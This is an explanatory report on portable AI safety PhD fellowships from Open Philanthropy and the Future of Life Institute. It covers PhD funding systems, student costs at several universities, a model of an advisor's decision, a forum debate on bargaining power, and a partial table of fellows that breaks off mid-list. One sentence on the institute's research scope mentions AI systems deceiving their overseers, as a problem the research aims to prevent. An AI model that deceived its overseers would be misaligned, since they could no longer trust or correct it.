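# Portable AI safety fellowships and PhD students' choice of advisor and university

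## What is a portable fellowship, and how else are PhD students paid?

A portable fellowship is money for a PhD that a funder awards to the student, who can use it at different universities and under different advisors. (An advisor, called a supervisor in Britain and elsewhere, is the professor who supervises a PhD student's research.) Most PhD students are instead paid from a professor's research grant or by the university that admitted them. Since 2018, two American funders concerned about the risks of advanced AI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, have run portable fellowships for PhD students in AI. One hope is that a student with independent money could do safety research (research intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) under a professor who has no grant for it. How much the fellowships can help with this depends on how universities ordinarily pay PhD students.

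### Who pays for a PhD

A PhD usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. The two main costs are the university's tuition and fees and the student's living allowance, or stipend. Students in the sciences seldom pay either themselves.

Many PhD students are paid as teaching or research assistants. A teaching assistant runs classes and marks coursework, which takes time but leaves the research topic open. A research assistant is paid to work on research covered by the advisor's grant, and in many fields that work becomes the thesis. Tuition coverage, like the stipend, can depend on the post. UT Arlington's *Student Acknowledgement and Acceptance of STEM Doctoral Research or Teaching Assistant Fellowship* makes the student liable for the semester's waived tuition if the appointment drops below half time.

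Grants tie students to topics because professors win them by promising specific work. A proposal sets out questions, methods and a budget, which often includes funding for one or two students. The funder pays for that work and expects reports on it. If a student paid from the grant spends three years on something else, the professor has nobody paid to do the promised work. Funders differ in how closely they check, and a broadly worded grant allows more freedom than a contract with deliverables, but few professors can ignore the wording altogether.

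Money for AI safety often comes in this form too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It covered research expenses, start-up packages for new academic laboratories, and salaries for single projects of six months to two years. A professor who wins such a grant can hire PhD students to do safety research, but they can do it only in that laboratory, and a two-year project ends well before most PhDs do.

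Countries differ in how closely they tie PhD admission to funding. In the United States, a department's admissions committee normally picks the students, and an offer from a strong programme usually includes several years of funding from a mix of university money, teaching and research assistantships. The source of funding often changes during the degree. At the University of Rochester's medical school, the school pays a PhD student's tuition throughout and, for students in the basic sciences, the stipend for the first twelve months. From the second year until the student finishes, the advisor pays the stipend and health insurance, so a student can start without an advisor's money but soon needs it to continue. Funding can also matter when a student changes advisor. Caltech's *Change of Advisor Request* (2023) form includes a yes-or-no question on whether the new advisor will provide the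 stipend.

British universities often decide admission and funding separately. A department can offer a student a place with a named supervisor but no money. The student then competes for a studentship from a research council, the university or a charity, and may have to give up the place if they don't get one. Some studentships are tied to a particular subject and location. For instance, the University of York advertised a PhD in safe AI with a January 2026 deadline, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. It paid tuition and a stipend of £31,000 to students who qualified for home fees, and £21,000 to international students.

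In Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic countries, a doctoral student is often an employee. A professor with a project grant advertises a post on a particular topic, so the student gets the job offer and the PhD place more or less together. Students pay little or no tuition. Some graduate schools admit students first and match them with professors later, and some students have scholarships, but project posts are common enough that a student with an unusual topic may find no vacancy for it.

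The effect of an outside award therefore depends on where the student is applying. For someone with an offer from a strong American department, it mostly changes who pays them and what they have to do in return. For someone with an unfunded British place, it can determine whether they do a PhD at all. In continental Europe, it can let a student start a PhD without an advertised vacancy, provided that a professor is willing to supervise them.

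### Three kinds of funding

Advisor-bound funding is a grant held by a professor, who hires students to do the work it describes. The Rochester stipend depends on the advisor in this way from the second year on. If the student and advisor stop working together, the student needs another professor with funding.

University-bound funding is a studentship that can be used only at one university or in one doctoral programme. Under the University of Texas at Austin's *Requirements and Stipulations for Fellows*, for example, a fellow who transfers to another institution loses the university's offer of support, and a fellow who wants to change major while holding the award needs permission from the graduate school. The student does not depend on any one professor's grant, but can choose only among professors at that university.

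Portable funding goes to the student, who takes it to a university and advisor of their choice. Examples are the Future of Life Institute's award and the much larger US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. According to Georgia Tech's *NSF GRFP FAQ 2026*, NSF fellows may switch field or degree programme after the first year if the new one is eligible.

Universities use the word "fellowship" for different funding arrangements. Rochester uses it for a package that the advisor largely pays for, and Arlington for teaching and research assistantships. At the MGH Institute of Health Professions, a graduate school in Boston, a "doctoral fellowship" has meant a working position that the programme arranges. According to the school's *Changes to Doctoral Fellowships*, a student who accepts such a position commits to it for up to two years, but a student with other means of support need not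 take one.

Portable awards also tend to leave some costs uncovered. One department's guidance in the University of Maryland's *External Fellowships* says that holders of most outside awards must arrange their own health insurance. When a fellowship does not meet the full cost of a student, an advisor or department may add money, called a top-up. The guidance also describes a pilot scheme, new in 2024–25, for students whose federal fellowships pay less than the campus minimum for graduate assistants. Without such a scheme, a student who wins an outside award can have less to live on than a classmate who works for a professor.

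The money does not always go straight to the student, either. GFSD, an American fellowship programme in science and engineering, sends its allowance through the university. The fellow must first return a status report signed by the advisor, according to GFSD's *Current Fellows*. An advisor who doesn't control the size or source of an award may therefore still have to sign a form before the student gets paid.

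### Two harder cases

Some awards go to students who already have a university and an advisor. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) records that six of the seven students in the first class of Open Philanthropy's fellowship were already enrolled. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a smaller grant of $41,869 to an anonymous student for the third and fourth years of a PhD in machine learning, with a focus on AI forecasting. Such an award is a portable fellowship if its terms would let the student take the money elsewhere. But the student had chosen the university, and almost always the advisor, before winning it. The money may have let them change topic, drop a teaching job or look for a second advisor at the same university. It cannot explain why they chose Stanford or Oxford, so a count of where fellows studied is misleading unless it takes into account who was already enrolled.

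Other awards can move only with approval. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder, gives fellowships to individuals and allows transfers. In 2009, NIH's *Fellowship Transfer* guidance required the university that the fellow was leaving to submit a request signed by the fellow, the sponsor (the professor in charge of the training) and a university official, and to give up its rights in the award. NIH then sent the new university a new award notice covering the remaining stipends. In other instructions, NIH expects the training to continue as reviewers approved it, and a fellow whose plan changes in scope may have to go through peer review again.

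This is still portable funding, because the unspent money moves with the student. But the transfer is slower than the word "portable" suggests, and requiring the old sponsor's signature comes close to giving the sponsor a veto. Whether the award is portable depends on the grounds on which someone can refuse the transfer. A funder that checks whether the new institution meets the award's conditions limits where the student can go, but the award is still portable. If the old advisor could refuse for any reason and keep the money, the award would be tied to the advisor.

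### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran its fellowship for five classes. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the classes from 2018 to 2022, with funding that adds up to about $8.7 million for 40 students, or roughly $218,000 each. Every class total was an estimate that depended on future tuition and exchange rates.

Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research costs. Under the 2020 terms, published in the graduate student newsletter UCSB GradPost, funding ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, and full-time students in any country were eligible. The programme took students interested in any research topic within AI. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited current and incoming students to apply for the final class, including students who already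 had funding and liked the programme's mission and community.

Open Philanthropy selected fellows partly for their interest in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI, along with academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning. Fellows then had what it called a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of research were most valuable and to act on their own judgment. The first class included a student whose work had produced a champion poker program, which few people would call safety research. The award was motivated by safety but not restricted to it, so a fellow's presence in a laboratory does not by itself mean that anyone there was working on safety.

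Open Philanthropy's stated intent was to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community with a culture of trust and debate. It hoped fellows would form this community with "like-minded students and professors". The statement did not mention winning over professors who were not like-minded, though individual staff may have hoped for that.

### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

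The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and began with students starting in 2022. The funding closely resembles that of Open Philanthropy's fellowship. The two funders split the cost equally for five students whom both had chosen in 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

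| | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2018 to 2022 | 2022 to 2026 |
| Stipend | $40,000 a year | $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada; adjusted to local conditions elsewhere |
| Tuition and fees | To the end of the fifth year of the PhD | Five years, with extension possible |
| Research costs | $10,000 a year | $10,000 fund |
| Subject | Any topic within AI | "AI existential safety", as the funder defines it |
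| Students already enrolled | Eligible, even with other funding | Eligible if they would otherwise have no funding for such research |

Neither funder's stipend kept up with inflation. Open Philanthropy paid $40,000 in 2020 and the Future of Life Institute offered the same amount in its 2025 round, though US consumer prices had risen by roughly a quarter in between. A fellow at a university with a minimum stipend above $40,000 would need a top-up.

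Eligibility widened soon after the programme began. On 23 September 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) described an award for people starting a PhD in 2022, not for existing students. By 4 October, the Future of Life Institute had opened it to existing students who lacked other funding for this research. The institute also refunds shortlisted applicants who are not yet enrolled for the application fees of up to five PhD programmes.

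The larger difference from Open Philanthropy is the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines existential safety research as work on how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, such as extinction, and on how to prevent one. This includes research on how to check whether a system's future behaviour could be catastrophic, and on how to give AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers. The institute also values work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars and on reducing racial bias in predictions of reoffending, but such work qualifies only if applicants show a coherent plan for extending it to existential risk.

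The same condition applies to work that makes AI more capable in general. One of the institute's examples is building agents that pursue objectives in environments they can only partly observe, which describes a poker program fairly well. A student with that topic could hold Open Philanthropy's award without special justification, but would have had to argue for the Buterin one. This makes a Buterin fellow's topic easier to interpret, but it also gives the fellow less room to compromise with a professor.

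The award also carries a condition about work after the PhD, which applies to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence without pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Anyone who accepts the award must confirm that they know the institute considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow goes to work for such a company, even on a safety team. They must also agree that if they take a job at one within two years of completing the fellowship, they will give half of their gross pay each month, and half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both sides.

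The two-year limit applies to when the job starts. The clause sets no end date for the donations, so read literally, they last as long as the job. The institute's stated aim is a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. The clause doesn't restrict advisors, who may consult for the same companies or take their grants. It is most likely to affect students' choice of advisor and university by changing who applies, since students who expect to work at a leading AI company have a reason to look for other funding. There seem to be no figures on how many students the clause has put off.

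### Changing advisor or university

Under the institute's 2025 call for the Buterin fellowship, reproduced by the grants database Granted AI, fellows who change advisor keep their funding only if the new advisor confirms support for their existential safety research, as the first one had to. The call sets no geographic limits on host universities and has no separate rule for changing university, but a student who moves will usually have a new advisor and so face the same condition. Fellows also submit a progress report of about a page every summer to show that they remain eligible. By the test above, the fellowship is portable, but only to advisors who support the student's existential safety research.

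Open Philanthropy published less about this. Neither the 2020 terms nor Bergal's call for the final class mentions what happens if a fellow changes advisor or moves to another university. The programme could be flexible about timing, since one member of the 2022 class deferred the start of the award until 2023. The award was fairly clearly portable at the start of a PhD, because incoming students could win it and nothing tied it to particular institutions. It is an assumption that fellows could also move it partway through a PhD, though a reasonable one because the programme left so much else to them.

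Timing also matters for students who have not yet enrolled. In the last Buterin round, applications closed on 21 November 2025 and the institute promised offers by the end of March 2026. Many American universities ask admitted students to decide by 15 April. A successful applicant could therefore take the fellowship into account when choosing between professors who had accepted them, but it would come too late to change most rejections because many departments would already have chosen whom to admit.

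### What is open in late 2026

Neither of the two main programmes is taking applications. Open Philanthropy lists no class after 2022. The Future of Life Institute has announced that it will accept no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction, and it has given no date for reopening. The pause also covers its postdoctoral and US-China AI governance fellowships, according to the institute's *Fellowships*.

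The closest substitute with fixed terms is a narrower fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds PhD students at any accredited university in the world to study cooperation problems involving AI systems. The foundation generally does not consider work on aligning a single AI system with a single person, which excludes much safety research. It renews the award each year as long as the research stays within cooperative AI, even if the student departs from the original proposal. It pays up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, minus what the student already gets, so someone with a $25,000 stipend receives $15,000. The first round, in 2024, also covered tuition where a student had to pay it. The 2026 round, with decisions due that January, did not cover tuition and offered at most three years of funding, according to the listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI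 (2026)*. An American student on those terms would need somebody else to pay the tuition and probably to fund the last two years of the PhD.

Coefficient Giving also still funds individuals through its career development programme, which can pay for graduate study. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a PhD in machine learning to help reduce risks from advanced AI. The listing *Career Development and Transition Funding* marks the opportunity as recurring and open to people anywhere. The money is portable because the applicant picks the graduate programme. However, it comes from a general fund, so PhD students compete with people who want to take an unpaid internship or a professional certificate, and it does not come with a class of fellows.

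## How does a student's own funding change what an advisor will agree to?

A professor who takes on a PhD student commits money and several years of supervision, and usually gives up the chance to take another student. A portable fellowship covers most of the money. In deciding whether to agree to a safety topic, the professor still has to weigh the supervision time and the lost chance to take another student against how much they want the research.

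### The advisor's decision

Suppose a professor could put a yearly dollar value on everything that bears on the choice. B is the research benefit the professor expects from a particular student on a particular topic, such as papers, reputation and results that help the rest of the laboratory. S is the cost of the time spent supervising, and M is the money the professor has to find. V is what the professor would gain, after the same kinds of costs, from the next-best student. The professor should agree if

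B − S − M > V.

No professor calculates this, and B is mostly a guess about someone who has barely started doing research. If an outside award pays an amount A towards the professor's costs, the condition becomes

B − S − (M − A) > V.

The award changes the professor's decision only if the student would otherwise fall short of the next-best student by less than A. The professor would accept a stronger student without the award and refuse a weaker one even with it. B stays the same, because the award doesn't make the professor more interested in the topic. S may be higher for a safety topic than for a familiar one, because the professor has to learn the literature too.

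The inequality leaves out the limits a grant places on the research topic. A professor can't support work on a topic outside all their grants, even a promising one, unless they have unrestricted money such as a gift. An outside award removes that restriction and also lowers M. For a student who wants to do safety research under a professor with no safety grant, removing the restriction may matter more than lowering M. Chen, who won a US National Science Foundation (NSF) graduate fellowship in materials research, adds that NSF fellows can even depart from their fellowship proposals.

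Sometimes the award makes no difference to the advisor. M is already close to zero when the university pays, as Rochester's medical school does for the first year of many PhDs. A professor with plenty of money and no spare time cares mainly about S. If the next-best student also has a fellowship, V rises too and the two awards roughly cancel out. In Britain, a supervisor seldom pays the fees or living costs of a student with an unfunded place, so the award helps the student but changes little for the supervisor.

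V depends on what limits the size of the laboratory. A professor with time for only one more student must choose between the fellow and the next-best applicant. A professor with time for two students but money for one can take both, so the fellow only has to be better than no additional student, and V is zero. A fellowship therefore helps most with advisors who are short of money but not of time. Benjamin Blackburn, a chemistry PhD student, similarly told Virginia Tech's news service that when an interesting research group is poorly funded, a fellowship "removes that issue from the equation". Blackburn had not won the NSF award, so this was a view about how fellowships work, not a personal experience.

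### What a student costs in 2026–27

A research assistant's tuition at MIT costs a professor's grant $30,024 for the academic year. Full tuition is $66,720, according to MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026), and MIT subsidizes 55% of it for research assistants on sponsored funds, according to its *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). MIT also covers summer tuition for research students who are not taking courses. It has done so since 1999, partly to reduce what students cost grants, according to *Summer 2026 Tuition Subsidy and Internship Rate for Graduate Students* (2026).

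A research assistant's stipend is harder to estimate. MIT pays doctoral students on fellowships $52,764 a year from June 2026, but research assistants' pay was still under negotiation then. In *Update on GSU negotiations* (2026), Darmofal, an MIT vice chancellor, wrote that the graduate union had declined a 12-month extension with a 3% raise, the same raise that fellows got. Okoli (2026) reported in *MIT/Harvard strike scorecard* that the union's members ratified a new contract in November. The fellowship rate is a reasonable estimate of an assistant's pay, which may be somewhat higher.

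Universities also add overhead to grant spending, a percentage that pays for buildings and administration. MIT's provisional rate for fiscal 2027 is 62%, according to its *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. The rate applies to a research assistant's pay but not to tuition or fellowships, so it adds $32,714. MIT pays for the student's health insurance centrally. In total, the grant pays about $115,500 a year, more than twice what the student receives.

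An award on the terms of the Vitalik Buterin fellowship would pay the student's tuition and fees and a stipend of $40,000. If the professor uses unrestricted money to raise the stipend to MIT's standard level, the remaining cost is $12,764 a year, or 11% of the original bill, which saves the professor roughly $103,000 a year. Health insurance could add $5,148 if neither the award nor MIT pays for it.

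The funder spends slightly more than that, about $107,000 before any research costs. An assistant's tuition is subsidised, but a fellowship normally has to pay the full charge, so $36,696 of the funder's money covers tuition the professor's grant would never have paid. But the professor also saves the overhead on an assistant's pay, which the fellowship doesn't have to replace.

Costs elsewhere are quite different. The University of California wages below are the top step in its *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* from October 2026, for half-time work over twelve months. The other University of California amounts are 2025–26 rates from an Irvine example in its *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026), for a student who pays out-of-state tuition, without the extra benefits for dependants. They measure what the student gets, some of which the professor's grant may not have to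 pay. The engineering figures for the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) come from its *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), which uses the minimum PhD stipend.

| Dollars a year | MIT | University of California | UAB engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend or wages | 52,764 | 53,760 | 30,000 |
| Tuition and fees | 30,024 | 31,660 | 17,442 |
| Health insurance and other charges | paid centrally | 6,847 | 3,146 |
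| Overhead | 32,714 | not included | not included |
| Total | 115,502 | 92,267 | 50,588 |
| Stipend gap after a $40,000 award | 12,764 | 13,760 | 0 |
| Possible insurance and other charges after the award | 5,148 | 6,847 | 3,146 |

The award exceeds UAB's minimum stipend by $10,000, so a professor there could take on a student almost for free, and the student could still be better off than students on the minimum. The same is true at the lowest step of the California scale, which is $38,088 a year.

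However, a fixed stipend loses value during a five-year PhD. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* tells science professors to budget $37,500 for a research assistant in 2026–27, rising to $44,000 in 2030–31. A fellow on a fixed $40,000 would start $2,500 above that scale and finish $4,000 below it.

Suppose the next-best applicant would work on the professor's funded project, doing research worth $200,000 a year to the professor, and that supervision costs $40,000. After MIT's $115,500 bill, V is about $44,500. Without an award, a student with a safety topic who needs the same supervision would have to offer more than $200,000 of benefit to win the place, even if the professor had unrestricted money to fund the student. With the award, the threshold falls to about $97,000, so the professor can accept a topic worth about half as much to the laboratory. If the topic needs twice as much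 supervision, the threshold is about $137,000.

The $200,000 and the $40,000 are invented, and different amounts would move the thresholds. But the example shows why a large award can help a student with a moderately interesting topic but not one whose topic the professor considers worthless.

### Computing costs

The table leaves out computing, which can cost more than the student. If a high-end GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models) rents for $3 an hour, the fellowship's $10,000 for research buys about 3,300 hours, enough to run one GPU for four and a half months or eight for seventeen days. This is plenty for a student who mostly proves theorems and may be enough for small experiments on existing models.

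A project that used eight GPUs continuously for half a year would cost about $105,000 at the same price, roughly the amount that the fellowship saves the professor at MIT. The research money would reduce this bill to about $95,000. In the example above, that would raise the threshold for the safety topic back to about $192,000 if the other student's project had no computing costs or a grant already covered them. A laboratory with its own machines avoids the rental bill, but the fellow's experiments can still delay everybody else's.

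Biology laboratories face a similar problem with experimental supplies. In *You Got NSF, Now What?*, a guide for new NSF fellows, MIT graduate student Mark G. (2019) recalls a classmate who wanted to work with expensive genetically modified animals. A laboratory turned the classmate down because the experiments would have cost far more than the fellowship brought in. Mark G. called this a fringe case and suggested that computational research might suit fellows better because its costs were low. That advice was reasonable for much of science in 2019, but it doesn't suit AI research that involves training large models.

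### How a top-up can restore the tie

A fellowship frees the student from the professor's grant only if the grant doesn't pay for what the fellowship leaves uncovered. At MIT that gap is $12,764, which is small compared with the full cost of a student, but few professors have much unrestricted money to cover it. Many would find it easier to give the student a small research assistantship on an existing project. Overhead then applies, which raises the cost to the grant to $20,678.

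A federal grant can pay only for work that benefits its own project. The top-up would be about a quarter of the student's income, so on a standard 20-hour assistantship it might correspond to about five hours of project work a week. In practice the project work and the student's own work are rarely that easy to separate, because the student uses the same code and attends the same meetings for both. The professor must also report to the funder and now has a legitimate reason to ask the student for results. A student could win a fellowship to work on safety and still spend much of the PhD on the professor's project.

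According to Mark G., the NSF fellowship in 2019 paid $34,000 for the stipend and $12,000 towards tuition, which together covered about half the cost of a student at MIT. Professors in Mark G.'s department had to pay the rest. A classmate with the fellowship therefore had trouble changing laboratories, and could move only because the new laboratory had recently won funding. A Buterin fellow would have had a smaller problem because that award covers tuition.

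Other universities don't let project grants fund top-ups. The University of Vermont's *FY27 Graduate Support Details* (2026), which covers engineering and mathematics, says that the student's college raises a low fellowship stipend to the normal level from its general fund. It describes this as "additional salary, not additional effort", so the fellow owes no extra work. The university's Graduate College does not allow top-ups even from private or state grants. A fellow at Vermont therefore keeps the freedom that the award was meant to provide, and the advisor doesn't need spare money for a top-up.

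A department can also pay the difference in return for teaching. Mark G. advised students choosing a university to ask each department where that money would come from. The answer may matter more than a few thousand dollars of stipend to a student who wants to do safety research in a lab with no safety grant.

### Does funding give students bargaining power?

People interested in AI safety have argued over how much independence such awards give students. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who fund and do this research, a pseudonymous poster, anon-a, proposed scholarships for PhD students in AI safety. Anon-a wrote that students who could bring money would be in the best position to negotiate good supervision, a good university and freedom in their research. The exchange probably dates from between 2018 and 2022, since another participant described Open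 Philanthropy's fellowship as a current programme.

One commenter doubted that having their own funding would give students much freedom, especially in the United States, because good candidates there seldom go without funding. The commenter added that even a student with an award usually needs a topic that excites the advisor, because otherwise the advisor will give less support. The commenter was unsure about this and asked people with PhDs in machine learning to weigh in.

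The two objections concern different parts of the inequality. If a strong candidate would get funding anyway, the award mostly saves the department or professor money and has little effect on who gets in. If the advisor finds the topic dull, B is low, and S may be high because the advisor gets little out of the meetings. A larger award can compensate for this up to a point, but it cannot improve the advisor's comments on a draft.

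anon-a answered that the scholarships would go to students who chose supervisors already interested in safety, and named Marcus Hutter and Jacob Steinhardt's surname alone as examples.

Both are AI researchers who were already known for work on the subject. This answers the objection about topics, but it means conceding part of the original claim. If the money works only with advisors who already like the topic, the fellowship helps a student whose preferred advisor is willing but short of money, but it doesn't help the student bargain for freedom from the advisor's interests.

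Some objected that good candidates already have funding. Anon-a replied that the proposal involved at most three scholarships a year, so the average PhD student's chances of finding other money mattered less than the potential benefit of funding the next student who had none. That is a fair answer if such students exist and are good. Anon-a had also suggested requiring admission to a top-ten university to guard against weak applicants, but in the United States a student with such an offer nearly always has funding already. The requirement would work better for students with unfunded places in Britain.

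Catherine, who worked on technical AI for Open Philanthropy, disputed a different part of the argument. anon-a had cited the organisation's AI fellowship as evidence that funders already thought early-career safety researchers were worth supporting. Catherine replied that most of the fellows were not safety researchers, and anon-a agreed to drop the example. The correction weakens the evidence that funders already held this view, but it doesn't affect how much a student can negotiate.

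Nobody in the exchange offered data, but the accounts by NSF fellows support anon-a's view on access to advisors, at least in laboratories where professors pay for students from grants. Mark G. found that in the first semester at MIT, students with the fellowship had a much easier time getting their preferred advisor and project. But fellows are strong students whom professors might have wanted anyway, and Mark G. was describing one university. The accounts also don't show whether advisors would accept topics that don't interest them.

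### When the award arrives

A student who wins an award before choosing a university can use it to compare offers, and occasionally to get a new one. Mark G. recalls a friend who received only rejections, won the NSF fellowship, contacted her first-choice department and got in. Chen also writes that several programmes will admit a rejected or waitlisted student who turns out to have funding, but advises against relying on this. An offer from the Buterin fellowship at the end of March may therefore still help some rejected applicants, but only if a department has space left and a willing advisor.

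After enrolment, the choice of university is mostly settled, but students may still be choosing an advisor, since some American programmes let them try several laboratories in their first year. An award that arrives during that year can still let a student join a laboratory that could not otherwise afford to take them. Later on, an award can mainly help a student change topic, add a second advisor or move.

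The anthropologist Hawks argues in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant* that the timing of an award can reverse its effect on a student's independence. In Hawks's view, students who win in the final year of an undergraduate degree can look for the best mentor in the country with much less concern for that mentor's funding, while those who win in the second year of a PhD become more closely tied to the advisor who helped write the proposal. An evaluation commissioned by the NSF found that 57.7% of the fellows in its sample were enrolled in a graduate programme when they won. That figure shows when students received the award, but Hawks's account of how it affected their choices is an argument from experience.

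Safety fellowships could have the same effect. Most of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows had already enrolled in PhD programs, and a Buterin fellow needs an advisor who supports the proposed research. An enrolled student who writes the application with their current advisor may get more money without changing their research plan.

The advisor's decision is also different when an enrolled student wants to change topic than it was at admission. The fellowship frees the grant money that paid the student's salary, but the professor still has to deliver the work the student was doing. If another student can take over that work, the professor loses little. If only the original student understands the experiment, the professor may object to the change even though it costs no money.

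A student who moves to another university must also persuade a new advisor to take them on, and may have to repeat courses or exams. Fellowship money can make that advisor easier to find, but by the fourth year the student has less of it left to offer.

### The funding squeeze of 2025–26

The forum commenter's claim that good American candidates seldom lack funding is probably less reliable now than when they made it. *AY2027 Stipend Levels*, MIT's May 2026 letter to students, cited "a significant reduction in federal research funding" and a higher federal tax on the university's endowment. MIT had already cut central funding for research assistants' tuition subsidies by 4% in fiscal 2026 and planned further cuts through fiscal 2028. Its schools and departments have to make up the difference, although professors keep their 55% subsidy.

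MIT is also admitting fewer students. College Help Guide, an admissions website and a weaker source than the university itself, reports a reduction of about 20%, or roughly 500 students, for 2026–27, excluding the business school and one master's programme in electrical engineering and computer science. This figure combines master's and PhD students, so the change for PhD students in AI could be larger or smaller. The website also reports that federally funded research spending and the number of new federal awards each fell by more than 20% in a year.

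Outside money should be worth more to a professor who has lost a grant. In the MIT example, the safety student had to offer about $97,000 of research benefit to be chosen over a student on a funded project. If the professor can no longer pay that other student, V falls to zero and the threshold drops to about $53,000. The university gains too, because a fellow whose award pays full tuition brings in more outside money than a subsidised research assistant.

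This assumes that the department can add a student who arrives with money. If the university has limited the number of places, perhaps because it also pays for insurance and summer tuition, the fellow may take a place from someone else. More unfunded applicants could also mean stronger competition for fellowships. The rise in a fellowship's value is a reasonable inference from the budgets, but there seem to be no published counts of students who got a place in 2026 because they had one.

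Meanwhile, the $40,000 stipend covers a smaller share of what a student costs. The University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), reported in February a tentative union agreement to raise the minimum doctoral stipend from $40,608 to $49,000. A fellow on $40,000 would have needed an extra $608 a year to reach the old minimum, but would need $9,000 a year to reach the new one. The advisor or department would have to find that money during the same round of cuts.

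## Which universities and advisors did AI safety fellows work with?

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have named 53 PhD fellows, 29 of whom studied at the University of California, Berkeley or at Stanford. About 39 seem to have started their PhD before they won the fellowship, so it came too late to affect their original choice of university. Among fellows whose advisor is listed, most of Open Philanthropy's worked with mainstream AI professors, while most of the Future of Life Institute's Buterin fellows worked with professors already known for safety research. No fellow seems to have said publicly that the money changed their choice of university or advisor.

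### The lists

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow. On its 2021 page, it counts four fellows in that year's class but describes five. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, lists five fellows and $1.3 million in funding for the class, rather than $1 million. The programme therefore funded 41 students with about $9 million, slightly more than the sum of Open Philanthropy's class totals.

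The Future of Life Institute listed 15 Buterin fellows in August 2026, six of them at Berkeley. By October it listed 17, still with six at Berkeley. Five of the 17 also held Open Philanthropy's award and count only once in the total of 53.

The institute's list places Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, where Jin is now an assistant professor, but Jin was a PhD student at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich. The list showed Yawen Duan as a 2023 fellow at Cambridge in August and as a 2026 fellow at Oxford in October. The institute does not explain the change. Duan may have kept the same award, which would make this the only visible case of a fellow taking the money to a different university, or may equally have given up the first award and won a second.

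### The coding rule

An advisor counts here as safety-sympathetic if there is evidence that they had published on AI safety, or publicly stated an interest in it, before the fellow arrived. Work on fairness, privacy or robustness is not enough, because much of it has no connection with advanced AI. An advisor counts as mainstream if no such evidence was found. A fellow with several advisors counts as having a safety-sympathetic advisor if at least one of them qualifies.

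Five professors meet the test:

- Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley has written several position papers on research agendas for AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*. Steinhardt also used to work for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*.
- Stuart Russell leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on making AI systems pursue what people want.
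- Anca Dragan at Berkeley supervised, with Russell and a third professor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's PhD research on value alignment, which a Computer History Museum profile describes.
- Hadfield-Menell is now a professor at MIT and advises students in its Algorithmic Alignment Group.
- David Krueger at Cambridge received support from Open Philanthropy in April 2021 as part of its funding for work on risks from advanced AI.

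Smitha Milli is the least certain case among the fellows coded as having a sympathetic advisor, because the museum's profile has no date and Milli was in the second year of a PhD with Dragan in 2019.

Five fellows are hard to classify. Felix Berkenkamp and Cynthia Chen worked on safe reinforcement learning with Andreas Krause in Zurich. Berkenkamp worked on robots that respect physical limits while they learn. This is safety in the engineering sense, and it may or may not show an interest in advanced AI. Jin described their own research in terms of alignment, but that is weak evidence about Jin's four supervisors. Dami Choi's co-supervisor, Chris Maddison, had held Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which selected for interest in AI's long-term effects. Angira Sharma's co-supervisor, Philip Torr, is on the Future of Life Institute's list of interested professors, but the institute does not say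 when he joined.

### The fellows

The first table covers Open Philanthropy's five classes. An asterisk marks the five fellows the Future of Life Institute also funded. "Enrolled" means the funder described the person as a PhD student, and "incoming" means it described them as about to start a PhD.

| Class | Fellow | University | Advisors | When selected | Advisor's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
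| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Percy Liang | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Oxford | Yee Whye Teh, Arnaud Doucet | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause, Angela Schoellig | Enrolled | Doubtful |
| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | MIT | Roger Levy, Joshua Tenenbaum | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | Berkeley | Not named | Incoming | Unknown |
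| 2018 | Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Tuomas Sandholm | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Oxford | Andrea Vedaldi | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Yee Whye Teh | Enrolled | Mainstream |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | MIT | Not named | Enrolled | Unknown |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | MIT | Not named | Enrolled | Unknown |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | Berkeley | Moritz Hardt, Michael Jordan | Enrolled | Mainstream |
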